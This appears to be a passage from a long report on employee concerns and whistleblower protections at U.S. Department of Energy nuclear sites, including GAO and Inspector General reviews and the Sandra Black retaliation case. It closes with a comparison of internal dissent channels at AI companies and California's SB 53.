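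DOE offices and contractors at 12 sites also assessed themselves, usually less carefully. People with little survey experience wrote many of the questions. Some employees had to sign in through a screen that warned their activity might be monitored. One organization considered a 25% response rate good. DOE's reviewers noticed these problems in February 2014 and advised against drawing firm conclusions, but DOE left that advice out of its summary report three months later.

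Other surveys went worse. At a Savannah River contractor, 18 of 97 employees responded after one employee questioned whether the electronic folder holding the answers was anonymous. At Hanford in 2012, DOE abandoned its first attempt at a survey because names could be linked to answers. During the second, participants said managers were pressing employees for favorable responses. The consultant then destroyed the written comments, possibly to protect the people who wrote them.

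The lowest response rate GAO found was about 5%. Suppose a contractor has 1,000 employees, 50 of them respond, and 45 of those say they feel free to speak. The contractor can report 90%, but nobody knows what the other 950 think, so the true share could be anywhere from 4.5% to 99.5%. A random sample of 50 would narrow that range a lot, but these 50 chose to respond. People who fear being identified are probably less likely to answer a survey about speaking up, which would make the 90% figure too high.

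DOE had not set a standard for judging survey results, which even a survey with a good response rate needs. At the Waste Treatment Plant, the contractor was pleased when 63 to 74% of respondents said they could raise concerns without fear of the consequences. DOE's independent reviewers got 72 to 80% agreement on a similar question but concluded that the area needed attention.

### Concerns that went back to the contractor

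Some contractors had put their ECPs in the human resources department or the general counsel's office. These departments also handle layoffs and defend the company when an employee sues over a dismissal. Another ECP reported to a vice president in the part of the company responsible for engineering and quality assurance. If the engineer with doubts about the fans had worked there, the person investigating her concern might have answered to the executive whose staff produced the calculation. The contractor moved this ECP twice during the audit, finally placing it under the executive vice president and chief executive, but DOE's rules did not stop the contractor from moving it back.

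DOE reviewed contractors' ECPs, but mostly checked things like resources, record keeping, publicity and whether there was a hotline. At the three sites GAO visited, these reviews included little or nothing about independence.

An employee who distrusted her company's ECP could take her concern to DOE's, but DOE might send it back to the contractor. At one site, DOE's ECP manager sent back 40% of concerns, transferring 14% to contractor organizations and referring another 26%. At another site, the manager rarely sent back more than one a year. Managers most often said they did this because the contractor's own program was better suited to investigate. That may often be true, since the contractor's staff know the plant. But DOE's guidance did not generally require the manager to tell the employee beforehand or ask her permission. GAO warned that sending a concern back could also jeopardize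 her anonymity.

A DOE ECP manager described a more direct threat to anonymity. A contractor at his site used the Freedom of Information Act to get records of an employee's dealings with DOE's ECP, then warned its staff at an all-hands meeting not to take concerns there. Officials told GAO that the number of concerns from that company's employees fell sharply. The manager asked DOE's lawyers at the site for help and got none. He later received a concern about a contractor's nuclear quality program and thought he had to tell DOE's site manager, but feared that the contractor would find out who had complained. He said he would not use the ECP if he had a concern himself.

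Every DOE ECP manager GAO asked about chilled work environments knew of contractors that had created them. These managers could not penalize a contractor. DOE's contracting officers could, but at the three sites they generally passed the problem back to the company. In 20 years, DOE had issued two violation notices to contractors for retaliation.

Even a good investigation could leave the person who complained worse off. In October 2015 a subcontractor told DOE's ECP that schedule was taking priority over safety because of unrealistic construction deadlines. A federal investigator agreed and wrote to the prime contractor recommending changes. The subcontractor lost its contract the day after the letter arrived.

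### Sandra Black at Savannah River

Sandra Black started at the Savannah River Site as a secretary in 1980, became a safety engineer, and began investigating employee concerns in 1994. From 2009 she ran the Employee Concerns Program (ECP) for Savannah River Nuclear Solutions (SRNS), the company that operates the site. According to her January 2014 appraisal, she met and frequently exceeded her goals. The company gave her a $2,500 award that September. The fullest account of her case is the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Retaliation Complaint pursuant to Title 41 United States Code Section 4712* (2017).

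On October 27, 2014, Black and her assistant met with GAO's auditors. Her supervisor, Vice President Beth Bilson, had told her that she could say whatever she wanted, including things that reflected badly on the company. Black later told the Inspector General that she had given GAO four examples of interference:

- An employee said that managers had retaliated against him for calling a subcontractor incompetent. The ECP substantiated his concern. The company's deputy general counsel told Black and then her assistant to change the finding, and both refused.
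- Nuclear safety employees said they would not report hazards because they feared retaliation. The ECP agreed that there was a problem, but two vice presidents refused to do anything about it. One of them wrote a rebuttal that identified the employees.
- Somebody reported that the company was storing excess chemicals improperly. When Black briefed senior managers, one of them called that person a "rat."
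- Employees complained that they were not paid for their lunch period. The deputy general counsel pressed Black to close the concern and leave it to the company's lawyers.

On November 17 Bilson told Black that she was being transferred to a new position, which had no written job description. Black protested to the company's president, Carol Johnson, and mentioned her interview with GAO. In early December Johnson let Black keep her job and had her report directly to Johnson. On December 8 human resources completed the paperwork to dismiss Black. On December 16 the company announced her new reporting line by email. It dismissed her on January 7, 2015, for "unsatisfactory job performance."

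Johnson told the Inspector General's investigators that Black took too long to resolve concerns, got along badly with other managers and had been belligerent about the transfer. She also considered it disrespectful that Black made senior managers sign confidentiality agreements before telling them who had filed a concern. Johnson said she had thought about whether firing the head of the ECP would discourage employees from using it, and had decided the program would be more effective without Black.

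The complaint about slowness may have had some basis. Bilson also thought the ECP took too long, and Black believed that a concern had to stay open until every correction was complete, a stricter standard than the one in DOE's 1999 guide. But Black said that managers in at least one of her cases had refused to fix anything. The complaint about confidentiality agreements is much weaker. Protecting names was part of her job, and she had good reason to be careful if a vice president had already exposed some of them.

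The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found no direct evidence that Black's interview with GAO had led to her dismissal. But human resources had finished the paperwork six weeks after the interview, and that timing was enough to meet her burden of proof. The company then had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. It could not produce any document criticizing her work. Johnson said she had reviewed Black's appraisals, but she did not know about the award. In January 2017 the Inspector General concluded that the company had failed to prove its case. That finding does not establish that managers had interfered in the four cases.

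The Department of Energy's Office of Hearings and Appeals rejected Black's first complaint because she had also filed one with the Department of Labor about the same dismissal, as its *In the Matter of Sandra Black* (2015) explains. In 2017 the office found that the company had fired her illegally, according to Weapons Complex Monitor's *DOE Office Says SRNS Retaliated Against Whistleblower* (2017). DOE ordered the company to rehire her and pay nearly $372,000 in back pay, benefits and damages, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The company said she would return on April 1 to run the ECP again, almost 27 months after it dismissed her. That November, the Department of Energy (2017) proposed a $320,000 penalty and called the violation "particularly egregious" because senior managers were involved.

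Her dismissal had affected other employees long before that. DOE's ECP manager at the site noticed that many more SRNS employees were bringing their concerns to DOE. One of them pointed out that the company had fired its ECP manager and asked, "what do you think they will do to me?" Fear increased filings with DOE at Savannah River because employees no longer trusted the company's program, whereas it reduced filings at the site where a contractor had warned its staff away from DOE's ECP.

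### Six recommendations

DOE accepted five of GAO's six recommendations, some of them with qualifications.

| GAO's recommendation | DOE's response in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Have an independent third party regularly measure whether contractor employees are willing to raise concerns | Agreed, but said it would look at this in "select" assessments |
| Revise the ECP order and guidance to protect the programs' independence | Agreed |
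| Evaluate a new, temporary whistleblower program in which the Inspector General investigates complaints | Disagreed, because it had no authority to evaluate its Inspector General, but offered a general comparison with its existing program |
| Speed up a rule making retaliation over nuclear safety a safety violation | Agreed |
| Routinely collect information on proven retaliation from the Department of Labor and other sources | Agreed and said it had already done this, which GAO disputed |
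| Define what counts as evidence of a chilled work environment and what DOE should do about it | Agreed |

The Spokesman-Review reported that DOE was also stressing the importance of safety culture to its leadership.

In its recommendation on the ECP, GAO asked DOE to require that the placement and practices of contractors' programs not compromise their independence. GAO also asked for clear rules on when DOE could send a concern to a contractor, which would require DOE to either notify the employee or get her approval. It also asked DOE to set criteria for judging whether the contractors' programs were independent and effective.

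GAO would have accepted either notice or approval, but the choice matters a lot to the employee. If DOE only has to notify the engineer that her concern about the fans is going to her company, she learns of the risk but can't prevent it. If DOE needs her approval, she can refuse, though DOE may then have trouble investigating without the contractor's help.

GAO also did not say exactly where a contractor should put its ECP, and it did not compare the results of programs in different parts of an organization. It relied on the conflicts of interest it could see and on what ECP managers told it. That is reasonable evidence that a legal department is a bad place for an ECP, but it does not show how much a better location would help. GAO later closed the recommendation as implemented, although DOE still does not dictate where contractors place their programs.

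### Where a concerns office should sit

DOE leaves the placement to contractors because its orders set what a contractor must accomplish and let the contractor decide how. This fits its wider view that the managers who run the work are responsible for its safety. DOE's oversight officials told GAO that contractors were also the right people to evaluate their own safety culture and would get better at it with practice.

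There is a good argument for this view. Only line managers can buy larger fans, stop a job or discipline a supervisor who bullies people. If a separate office takes over every complaint, managers may start to treat safety as that office's problem. An outside office may also know too little about the plant to tell a serious objection from a weak one.

GAO and the watchdog groups were more worried about who judges the managers. Diane LoFaro, who helped lead the audit, told the Center for Public Integrity that DOE should assess its contractors' cultures instead of letting the contractors do it. Wyden said that when contractors grade themselves, "there is no failing grade." POGO's *GAO Report Confirms DOE has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers* called for an independent reporting process.

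These positions can be reconciled, because fixing a hazard and deciding whether it exists are separate jobs. Managers can remain responsible for replacing the fans while someone outside their chain of command decides whether the engineer is right. The chemical storage case at Savannah River shows why that decision should be independent. Bilson was responsible for the chemical program and also supervised the ECP manager who was investigating it. Bilson seems to have supported Black at times, but an employee deciding whether to complain about the chemicals could not have counted on that.

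Independence also has limits. According to Black, her office substantiated the nuclear safety employees' fears but could not make two vice presidents act. An office outside line management could easily have had the same problem, so it would also need a way to take a refusal to someone who could overrule it.

Moving the office higher in the organization would not have been enough to protect Black either. She had been reporting directly to the president for about a week when human resources completed the paperwork for her dismissal. She had access to the president, but the president could also fire her. A rule requiring DOE's consent before a contractor could remove its ECP manager would have protected her more directly, but only if DOE officials were willing to refuse. At the sites GAO visited, they usually left such problems to the contractor.

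## The rewritten employee concerns order, 2019 to 2026

DOE responded to GAO's criticism of its concerns offices mainly by rewriting the order that governs them. Deputy Secretary Brouillette signed Order 442.1B on January 31, 2019, replacing the 2001 order and the 1999 guide. *DOE O 442.1B, Department of Energy Employee Concerns Program* (Rodriguez de Varela, 2019) states that the order's purpose is to keep the program consistent across the department. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Revise DOE Order 442.1A* had promised the same consistency and support for a "safety conscious work environment," meaning one where employees feel free to raise safety issues.

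GAO had been more worried about independence than about consistency. The two differ because every site could follow the same procedure and still send concerns back to the people they were about.

The new order mainly directs DOE's own ECP managers, and an attachment covers contractors. Each program writes its own procedures. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's procedures from September 2019 show how the order works at a contractor's site, though other sites may differ in details such as deadlines.

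### One concern, from call to closure

Suppose a technician at Berkeley calls the laboratory's ECP manager on March 2 and says his crew signs off its monthly gas alarm tests without doing them. He could also have used an online form or told a supervisor, who would have had to pass the concern on.

The manager first interviews the employee to clarify the facts. If he gives his name and asks for confidentiality, the manager must protect it as far as possible but also warn him about the limits. A law, a court order or an urgent hazard could force the laboratory to identify him. Investigators may also find it hard to check his story without revealing who told it.

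An employee who stays anonymous avoids most of these risks, but the laboratory promises updates only to people whose identity it knows. UCOR, the Oak Ridge contractor, suggests that anonymous employees write from a fictitious email address outside the company's firewall, which at least gives the office a way to reply.

Next the manager screens the concern. If the alarms protect a room that people are using, there may be an imminent danger, so the manager must alert the responsible managers immediately and tell the technician about it. For other concerns, Berkeley requires only that the screening time suit the concern's nature and severity. The 1999 guide set fixed deadlines, but DOE cancelled it.

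The manager must also check for conflicts of interest and document how the laboratory will deal with them. The manager can dismiss a concern that is out of scope, too general to investigate or not made in good faith, and can try mediation if everyone agrees. A concern about skipped alarm tests would more likely lead to an investigation, a referral or a transfer. The manager can bring in outside experts for an investigation, and can investigate further after a referral if the other office's answer is incomplete.

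The Department of Energy's *Transfer of an Employee Concern* allows a transfer only when another process exists for the underlying issue. This limit is weak because a laboratory has a process for almost everything. At Berkeley, the manager must tell the technician about a referral or transfer but does not need his consent. Notice is the weaker of the two protections GAO had said it would accept.

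Berkeley's rules on transfers are also a little inconsistent. After a transfer, the manager has no further responsibility to the technician, but cannot close the case until the other office has documented its findings and the manager has checked them. If the manager follows the closure rule, a transfer is safer for the employee than DOE's definition implies.

Suppose the manager investigates. He or she writes a plan listing the questions, the documents and the people to interview. The investigators compare the signed test sheets with the alarms' electronic logs and find that several tests never happened. The manager marks the concern as substantiated and may recommend a remedy, but the technician's own division has to devise and carry out the repair. If the division is slow, the manager can tell senior managers.

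Berkeley aims to close most concerns within 120 calendar days, or by June 30 in this case, but allows more time for complicated cases or when staff are unavailable. The manager can close the case once the technician knows the outcome and the file lists the corrective actions. This can happen before anyone has tested the alarms, although a separate system should track the work. The Department of Energy's *Employee Concerns Program Process Flow Chart* (2021) also allows a case to close before the fix is tested, since the case closes after the ECP advises management.

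The technician learns whether the manager substantiated his concern and what the division will do about it. He does not get the details of the investigation, because they could expose the witnesses. That protection is sensible, but if the investigators checked the wrong alarms, he won't know to tell them.

### What changed from 2001

The comparison below draws on the Department of Energy's 2001 order, a later inspection by the DOE Office of Inspector General, and GAO's notes about the new order.

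| | 2001 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters office in charge | Office of Economic Impact and Diversity | Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security |
| Contractors' duties | Help DOE, inform staff and cooperate with checks | Accept and resolve concerns themselves, and tell DOE how they will correct what they find |
| Self-assessment by DOE's ECP managers | At least once a year | Within a year of the program's approval, then at least every two years |
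| Reporting | DOE's managers report quarterly and annually | DOE's managers use a central database; contractors report every six months |

The change in contractors' duties is probably the most important, because the old order did not itself require them to run concerns offices. When DOE added the new attachment to NLR's contract, it deleted a separate clause on employee concerns, presumably because the attachment now covered the subject.

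The move to the health and safety office also seems sensible, because its staff are more likely than those in a diversity office to understand a dispute about gas alarms. But the health and safety office later had to explain to auditors whether it supervised the program or only wrote the rules.

According to ExchangeMonitor, employees lost one clear protection under the new order, the right to have someone other than their immediate supervisor look into a concern. Berkeley's search for conflicts of interest would probably catch the worst cases, but the ECP manager there decides whether a conflict exists. Under the old rule, employees could simply refuse to have their supervisor investigate.

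Brouillette also explicitly limited the program to current employees. An engineer who resigns over a hazard may then feel freer to talk about it, but has to report it somewhere else.

Federal purchasing rules, rather than the order, require a contractor with credible evidence of certain federal crimes, such as fraud or bribery, to disclose it in writing to the Inspector General. The DOE Office of Inspector General had found contractors that failed to do this, including some that hired outside lawyers to investigate matters raised through their ECPs. An ECP can thus handle a concern diligently while the company withholds the result from the Inspector General.

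### Two contractors and their files

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Implementation of Employee Concerns Programs at Selected Office of Environmental Management Sites* (2019) examined how two cleanup contractors handled concerns: Fluor Idaho and Sandra Black's employer, Savannah River Nuclear Solutions (SRNS). The auditors tested the contractors against the 2001 order because the files they read ended in early 2018.

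At Fluor Idaho, the reviewers read all 46 case files from June 2016 to January 2018. At SRNS, they read a random sample of 32 of the 154 files going back to fiscal year 2013, plus three they chose for their subject matter. They found no evidence that either program had failed to handle concerns promptly, thoroughly and objectively.

This was good news for the program, especially at SRNS after Black's dismissal. It does not refute her account. Black had said that vice presidents refused to act on problems her office had confirmed, and the auditors did not evaluate what managers eventually did about substantiated concerns. They may also have missed the cases she described. If all four were among the 154 files, a random sample of 32 would have missed every one of them about 39% of the time:

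122/154 × 121/153 × 120/152 × 119/151 ≈ 0.39

The three extra files might have included one or more of them.

The auditors were less satisfied with how free employees felt to speak up. At SRNS, they repeated a survey that DOE's Idaho office had given to Fluor Idaho's staff in 2017.

| | SRNS | Fluor Idaho |
|---|---|---|
| Employees surveyed | 5,760 | 1,209 |
| Responses | 1,553 (27%) | 399 (33%) |
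| Would not use the ECP | 292 (19%) | 102 (26%) |

Fear of retaliation was the most common reason at SRNS, ahead of the belief that nothing would be done. Employees at Fluor Idaho most often cited a lack of trust in the company. The auditors cautioned that the answers might not represent everyone. Some respondents praised the programs, including one at Fluor Idaho who said they would not hesitate to use the ECP again.

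The auditors found firmer evidence of fear in the files. A Fluor Idaho investigation found that 15 people, 40% of one organization, were reluctant to raise concerns openly. At SRNS, DOE's local office offered one worried employee a meeting with a technical expert, but the employee had lost trust in the process and declined. One survey respondent said an SRNS manager had confronted employees after learning that somebody had reported a problem in his area. A few other respondents mentioned Black's dismissal, even though the company had reinstated her by then.

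The audit also allows a rough comparison of filing rates. SRNS received 154 concerns in five and a half years and Fluor Idaho received 46 in 20 months, so each received about 28 a year. Fluor Idaho had a much smaller workforce, so its yearly rate was about 23 per 1,000 employees surveyed, compared with about 5 at SRNS. Yet a larger share of Idaho employees said they would not use the program. They may have had more to complain about, or the two companies may have counted cases differently. Either way, the lower rate at SRNS is poor evidence that its employees trusted the program more or saw fewer hazards.

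DOE's Savannah River office could have noticed the problem earlier. Its annual reviews checked things like whether the contractor had a hotline and told employees when it closed their cases. The office skipped the 2016 and 2017 reviews to give a new ECP manager time to settle in. It still reviewed the program monthly in those years, but only with input from people who had used it, so it learned nothing from employees who were too afraid to file.

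The DOE Office of Inspector General made no formal recommendations, but it suggested that DOE tell the two contractors to write plans for improving openness, and that DOE apply the results at its other cleanup sites.

### The 2023 inspection

The second review, in September 2023, covered DOE's own management of the program. Inspectors from DOE's Office of Inspector General checked whether the department had followed the new order between January 2019 and May 2022. They interviewed the ECP director and surveyed ECP managers, and 35 federal and 30 contractor managers responded to the survey.

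Twelve managers said they had no approved program, although DOE had issued the order about three years earlier. Another seven had missed the first self-assessment. These were probably federal managers, since the self-assessment rule applies to DOE's own programs. If so, 19 of the 35 respondents had missed one of these basic steps.

The rule also had a loophole. A manager's first self-assessment was due a year after DOE approved the program, so a manager who never got approval never had to do one.

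Some managers said they relied on one plan for all the sites under their program office, which had 10 national laboratories in different states. DOE allows field offices to share a program only if the program is reasonably close to the employees it serves.

The inspectors found gaps at headquarters too:

- The director had made no site visits. She said that DOE had not considered them essential during the pandemic. Nine federal managers had been in their posts for four years or more without a visit.
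- She held monthly calls and gave informal training, but DOE had no formal curriculum. Her predecessor had started one and not finished it.
- DOE had not completed the required report on trends and lessons for about 10 years, so the lapse began well before the 2019 order.
- Contractors could not enter concerns in the central database. They emailed spreadsheets, and the director typed in the totals by hand.
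- The Office of Enterprise Assessments had never evaluated the program's overall effectiveness, although that was its job.

The inspectors blamed this partly on the order, which did not make clear who had to ensure that ECP managers did their jobs. The health and safety office said that oversight was not its responsibility but that of the heads of DOE's units and field offices. But the director, who worked in that office, had told the managers that she was responsible for making sure every site complied, and she had reviewed their plans.

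An office without an approved plan could still investigate a broken alarm well, so these failures don't show that ECP offices mishandled individual concerns. But headquarters had little chance of noticing an office that investigated poorly, and a manager at one site could easily miss a hazard that somebody at another site had already reported.

DOE accepted all five recommendations. It agreed to clarify oversight in the order, consider site visits, create training, finish the report and look at adding contractors to the database.

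### Why GAO closed its independence recommendation

GAO had initially found that the new order did not address all three parts of its recommendation, according to a letter to the Energy Secretary in which Senator Grassley's office (2024) quoted GAO. DOE had called it only a best practice for a contractor's ECP manager to report to a designated executive, and had set no specific criteria for judging whether a program was effective or independent.

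GAO later closed the recommendation as implemented, although the order had not changed. The health and safety office had sent GAO more information in July 2023 and September 2024 about how DOE applied the order. The most important item was an internal checklist for reviewing contractors' programs, which requires reviewers to make sure that an ECP is separate from line management and from the human resources, equal employment, ethics and legal departments.

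This is a reasonable standard, and it covers the placements that GAO criticized in 2016. Berkeley's arrangement might not meet it. The ECP manager there works in the Office of Institutional Assurance and Integrity and is also the laboratory's official for whistleblower reports, so a reviewer would have to decide whether that office counts as an ethics department. But GAO described only the checklist's contents and reported no results from its use. DOE can also change an internal checklist at any time, whereas a contractor must follow the attachment in its contract.

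Several of GAO's other reasons depend on the same offices that the Inspector General had found wanting.

| GAO's reason | Inspector General in 2023 | Do they conflict? | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The health and safety office periodically reviews contractors' ECPs | That office said it had no oversight responsibility for the program | Yes, unless the reviews started later or the office does not regard them as oversight | Completed checklists with dates |
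| Enterprise Assessments independently investigates safety concerns | It had never assessed the program's overall effectiveness | No, these are different tasks | A published assessment of the whole program |
| Contractors report every six months | DOE had not completed its own report for about 10 years | No, DOE could collect figures without analyzing them | The six-month reports and department-wide totals |
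| Contracting officers review contractors' ECPs | DOE needed to create training for contracting officers | Not directly, but untrained reviewers may miss problems | Their written reviews and any changes that followed |

The first conflict matters most. The dates could explain it. The inspectors finished in January 2023 and the office first wrote to GAO that July, so DOE may have started the reviews in response to the inspection. Or the office may have meant that it did not supervise DOE's own managers, which would leave it free to review contractors. Dated checklists from several sites would show which explanation is right, and whether any contractor had to move its ECP as a result.

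GAO also relied on DOE adding the attachment to all its contracts. The NLR and Fermilab contracts include it, but two contracts aren't enough to show that the rest do. A list of all the contracts, with the date each was changed, would show whether DOE added it everywhere.

GAO's decision looks generous, because GAO had asked DOE to revise the order and guidance to require independence but accepted a description of internal practice, much of it from the office that runs the program. The 2019 audit does not supply the missing evidence, since it tested how two contractors handled their files under the old order. The most useful test would be for independent specialists to take a random sample of closed concerns and check whether each finding was right and whether anyone had fixed the hazard. Neither GAO nor the Inspector General did that.

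GAO also closed its recommendation on chilled work environments. In 2023 it thought that DOE's 2018 safety policy did not define what the department should do about a contractor that created one. It later decided that the policy broadly defined the steps by pointing to DOE's existing rules and enforcement tools. An official dealing with a frightened workforce would still have to work out which tool to use.

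GAO had stronger reasons for closing two more recommendations. A rule that took effect in January 2017 made clear that DOE could fine contractors for retaliation over nuclear safety, and enforcement staff must now review Labor Department complaints every quarter. GAO closed the recommendation on the temporary whistleblower program as not implemented because DOE had completed only part of the evaluation before the program expired.

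### Surveys, figures and staff in 2026

The only GAO recommendation still open is that an independent third party regularly survey contractor employees. Enterprise Assessments has instead been evaluating the surveys that sites already use. Its earlier reviews found significant problems in how sites wrote, ran and analyzed them. In fiscal year 2025, it carried out 11 safety-related assessments and finished the last of these survey reviews.

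Enterprise Assessments was due to publish the lessons from this work in 2026. It is unclear whether the office had done so by October. GAO wrote that the finished work might fully address its recommendation, which it now described as helping DOE "to better evaluate safety culture surveys." That is a smaller goal than the one GAO set in 2016.

The surveys at Savannah River and Idaho suggest that DOE could do more without much difficulty. A DOE field office wrote one survey, and the Inspector General reused it at a different contractor, which made the results comparable. DOE could give the same survey at every site about every two years. The response rates of 27% and 33% show that independence alone would not solve the problem, but managers could at least see whether fear was rising or falling.

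Figures on concerns themselves are even scarcer. In September 2023 DOE told the Inspector General that it had drafted an activity report for fiscal year 2022, the first under the new order. It is unclear whether DOE released it or produced reports for later years. The counts from SRNS and Fluor Idaho are old, and the auditors did not break them down by type. So outsiders cannot tell whether most concerns are about safety or management, how many the ECP offices substantiate, or how many they transfer.

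DOE should be able to publish such figures without exposing anyone. Berkeley already records how many concerns it receives, their categories, their outcomes and how long they take, and sends a summary to DOE and the University of California twice a year. If other contractors do the same, headquarters mainly needs to use consistent categories and add up the results. It would have to combine the figures from small sites so that nobody could identify the one person who complained about a particular building.

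DOE has apparently not revised the order either. In response to the inspection, the ECP director said she would recommend putting the oversight duties in a single section. But DOE still listed the January 2019 version as current in November 2025, and Fermilab's contract still included it after the August 2026 changes. ECP managers therefore still seem to be working under the text that the inspectors found unclear.

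In May 2026, the Department of Energy's program page listed Yissel Castanon as director and gave separate hotlines for the department and its weapons agency. It is unclear how many people work for her. The Inspector General's survey was answered by 65 managers, so the whole complex had at least that many in about 2022, though some may have had other jobs as well. Headquarters needs enough staff to visit sites, train managers and analyze the contractors' reports, and in 2023 it had fallen behind on all three.

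## Dissent channels at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

AI companies have nothing like DOE's thirty years of audits, inspections and lawsuits over employee concerns. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a formal channel in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to deal with them. Ordinary whistleblower protections didn't help much because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet covered by any law.

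Five of the thirteen still worked at the companies. Four of those five, all at OpenAI, withheld their names, and they had some reason to. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the eight who had left, had risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage.

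The signatories wanted companies to give up such agreements, tolerate open criticism and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They also asked each company for a verifiably anonymous process for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. In return, they accepted that staff should try an adequate process of this kind before going public.

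The signatories asked for more recipients than DOE offered and for anonymity, which DOE refused, but they didn't ask for an answer. A company could arguably have met their request by delivering an anonymous memo to all three recipients, even if none of them ever replied. Under DOE's DPO process, a submitter got a written decision with reasons and could appeal it.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI opened an anonymous reporting line, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, according to the web page for its *Raising Concerns Policy*. That October it became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. Karl Koch, one of AIWI's two leaders, co-wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues, so that article and AIWI's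 account are not independent sources.

In January 2026 OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one. The new *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contract workers and anyone else providing services to the company. It separates misconduct, such as breaking a law or a company policy, from AI safety concerns, meaning any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

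Suppose a tester at OpenAI thinks that a model due for release could help people break into computer networks, and that the launch team has misread her results. OpenAI would prefer that she raise this in ordinary launch discussions, because judging such a concern takes a lot of context. But she can go to the Compliance team or the Integrity Line at any time. On the Integrity Line, she can stay anonymous and still answer reviewers' questions, which largely removes the practical reason for DOE's ban on anonymous DPOs.

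Compliance then reviews the concern with subject experts to find out "whether the right decision makers are making or have made" the decision, and whether they had enough information. If Compliance is satisfied on both points, it can stop there. Otherwise it can take the issue to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

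The process therefore checks who made the decision and what they knew. If the launch team had the tester's results but misread them, Compliance might find nothing wrong, whereas a DPO panel would have had to examine the results. OpenAI's approach is probably quicker, and it suits the common failure in which a warning never reaches the person in charge. It helps much less when everyone has heard the dissenter but nobody believes them, which was roughly the position of the scientists at Hanford.

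OpenAI has a stricter process for reports of misconduct than for safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it, and normally gives an update within 30 days. AIWI counts these timelines among the new policy's main improvements, but OpenAI sets them out only for misconduct. For a safety concern, Compliance promises to follow up and to tell the person who raised it when the review is over, but gives no deadline for either.

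How the tester describes her concern could therefore greatly affect how OpenAI handles it. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, as a safety concern, but lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If she can show that someone knowingly skipped a required test, she should get an investigator and an update within a month. If everyone followed the rules and the model is still dangerous, she gets the review without a deadline.

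AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations on the old policy, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before seeing the recommendations, so AIWI may have had less influence than that count suggests. AIWI still found no way to appeal, no direct route to the board committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome, and no clear account of how independent Compliance is from the legal department and executives.

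### Anthropic's narrower channel and three unpublished policies

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three main routes for staff to raise concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's commitments on AI safety.

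Anthropic has published its rules for the anonymous channel. AIWI points out that they are not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it has not made public. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies about their whistleblowing policies, Anthropic classed its own as non-public (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). But it gave the institute more detail about who is covered and how it protects confidentiality, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

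An Anthropic researcher who thinks a release breaks the scaling policy can report it through the published anonymous channel. That channel isn't meant for objections that the policy itself is too weak, so she would probably have to raise those in the forum. DOE's DPO process accepted challenges to established policy as well as to individual decisions.

AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies by January 2026, and it is unclear whether any of them has since. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI reported having a private policy that applied only to its own employees.

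The table compares the channels for safety concerns. "Unclear" means that the published summaries of Anthropic's policy do not settle the point.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Unpublished |
| Who may use it | All staff, including contract workers | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | xAI's own employees; otherwise unpublished |
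| Anonymous reports | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through an outside company's tool | Unpublished |
| Who reviews | Compliance, with subject experts | The Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports | Unpublished |
| Who decides | Whoever owns the decision, unless Compliance escalates it | Unclear | Unpublished |
| Deadlines | None for safety concerns | Unclear | Unpublished |
| Appeal | None stated | Unclear | Unpublished |
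| Reports to the board | Single cases "as appropriate"; no regular report stated | Unclear | Unpublished |

AIWI thinks companies that keep their policies private are unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI's, but that doesn't really follow. A company could run a good concerns office without publishing its rules, and DOE published its order while a dozen of its concerns managers had no approved program. But publication at least lets employees find out whether they have a right of appeal before they report anything.

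### What the law requires of a company

California made some of this compulsory in September 2025 with a law known as SB 53. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a database of AI legislation, puts the duty to run a channel on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to, and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Each must provide "a reasonable internal process" that does the following:

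1. It lets certain employees make disclosures anonymously.
2. It gives the person who made the disclosure a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done in response.
3. It puts the disclosures and the responses before the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the employee has accused.

The monthly update is better than anything OpenAI's policy promises the tester. AIWI noted that the policy did not commit to monthly updates or quarterly reports, although OpenAI may provide both in practice.

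However, the law requires this process only for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes them as "a select group." A tester who evaluates dangerous capabilities should qualify, but a billing engineer who happens to find a safety flaw probably would not. AIWI commended OpenAI for not limiting its anonymous line in this way.

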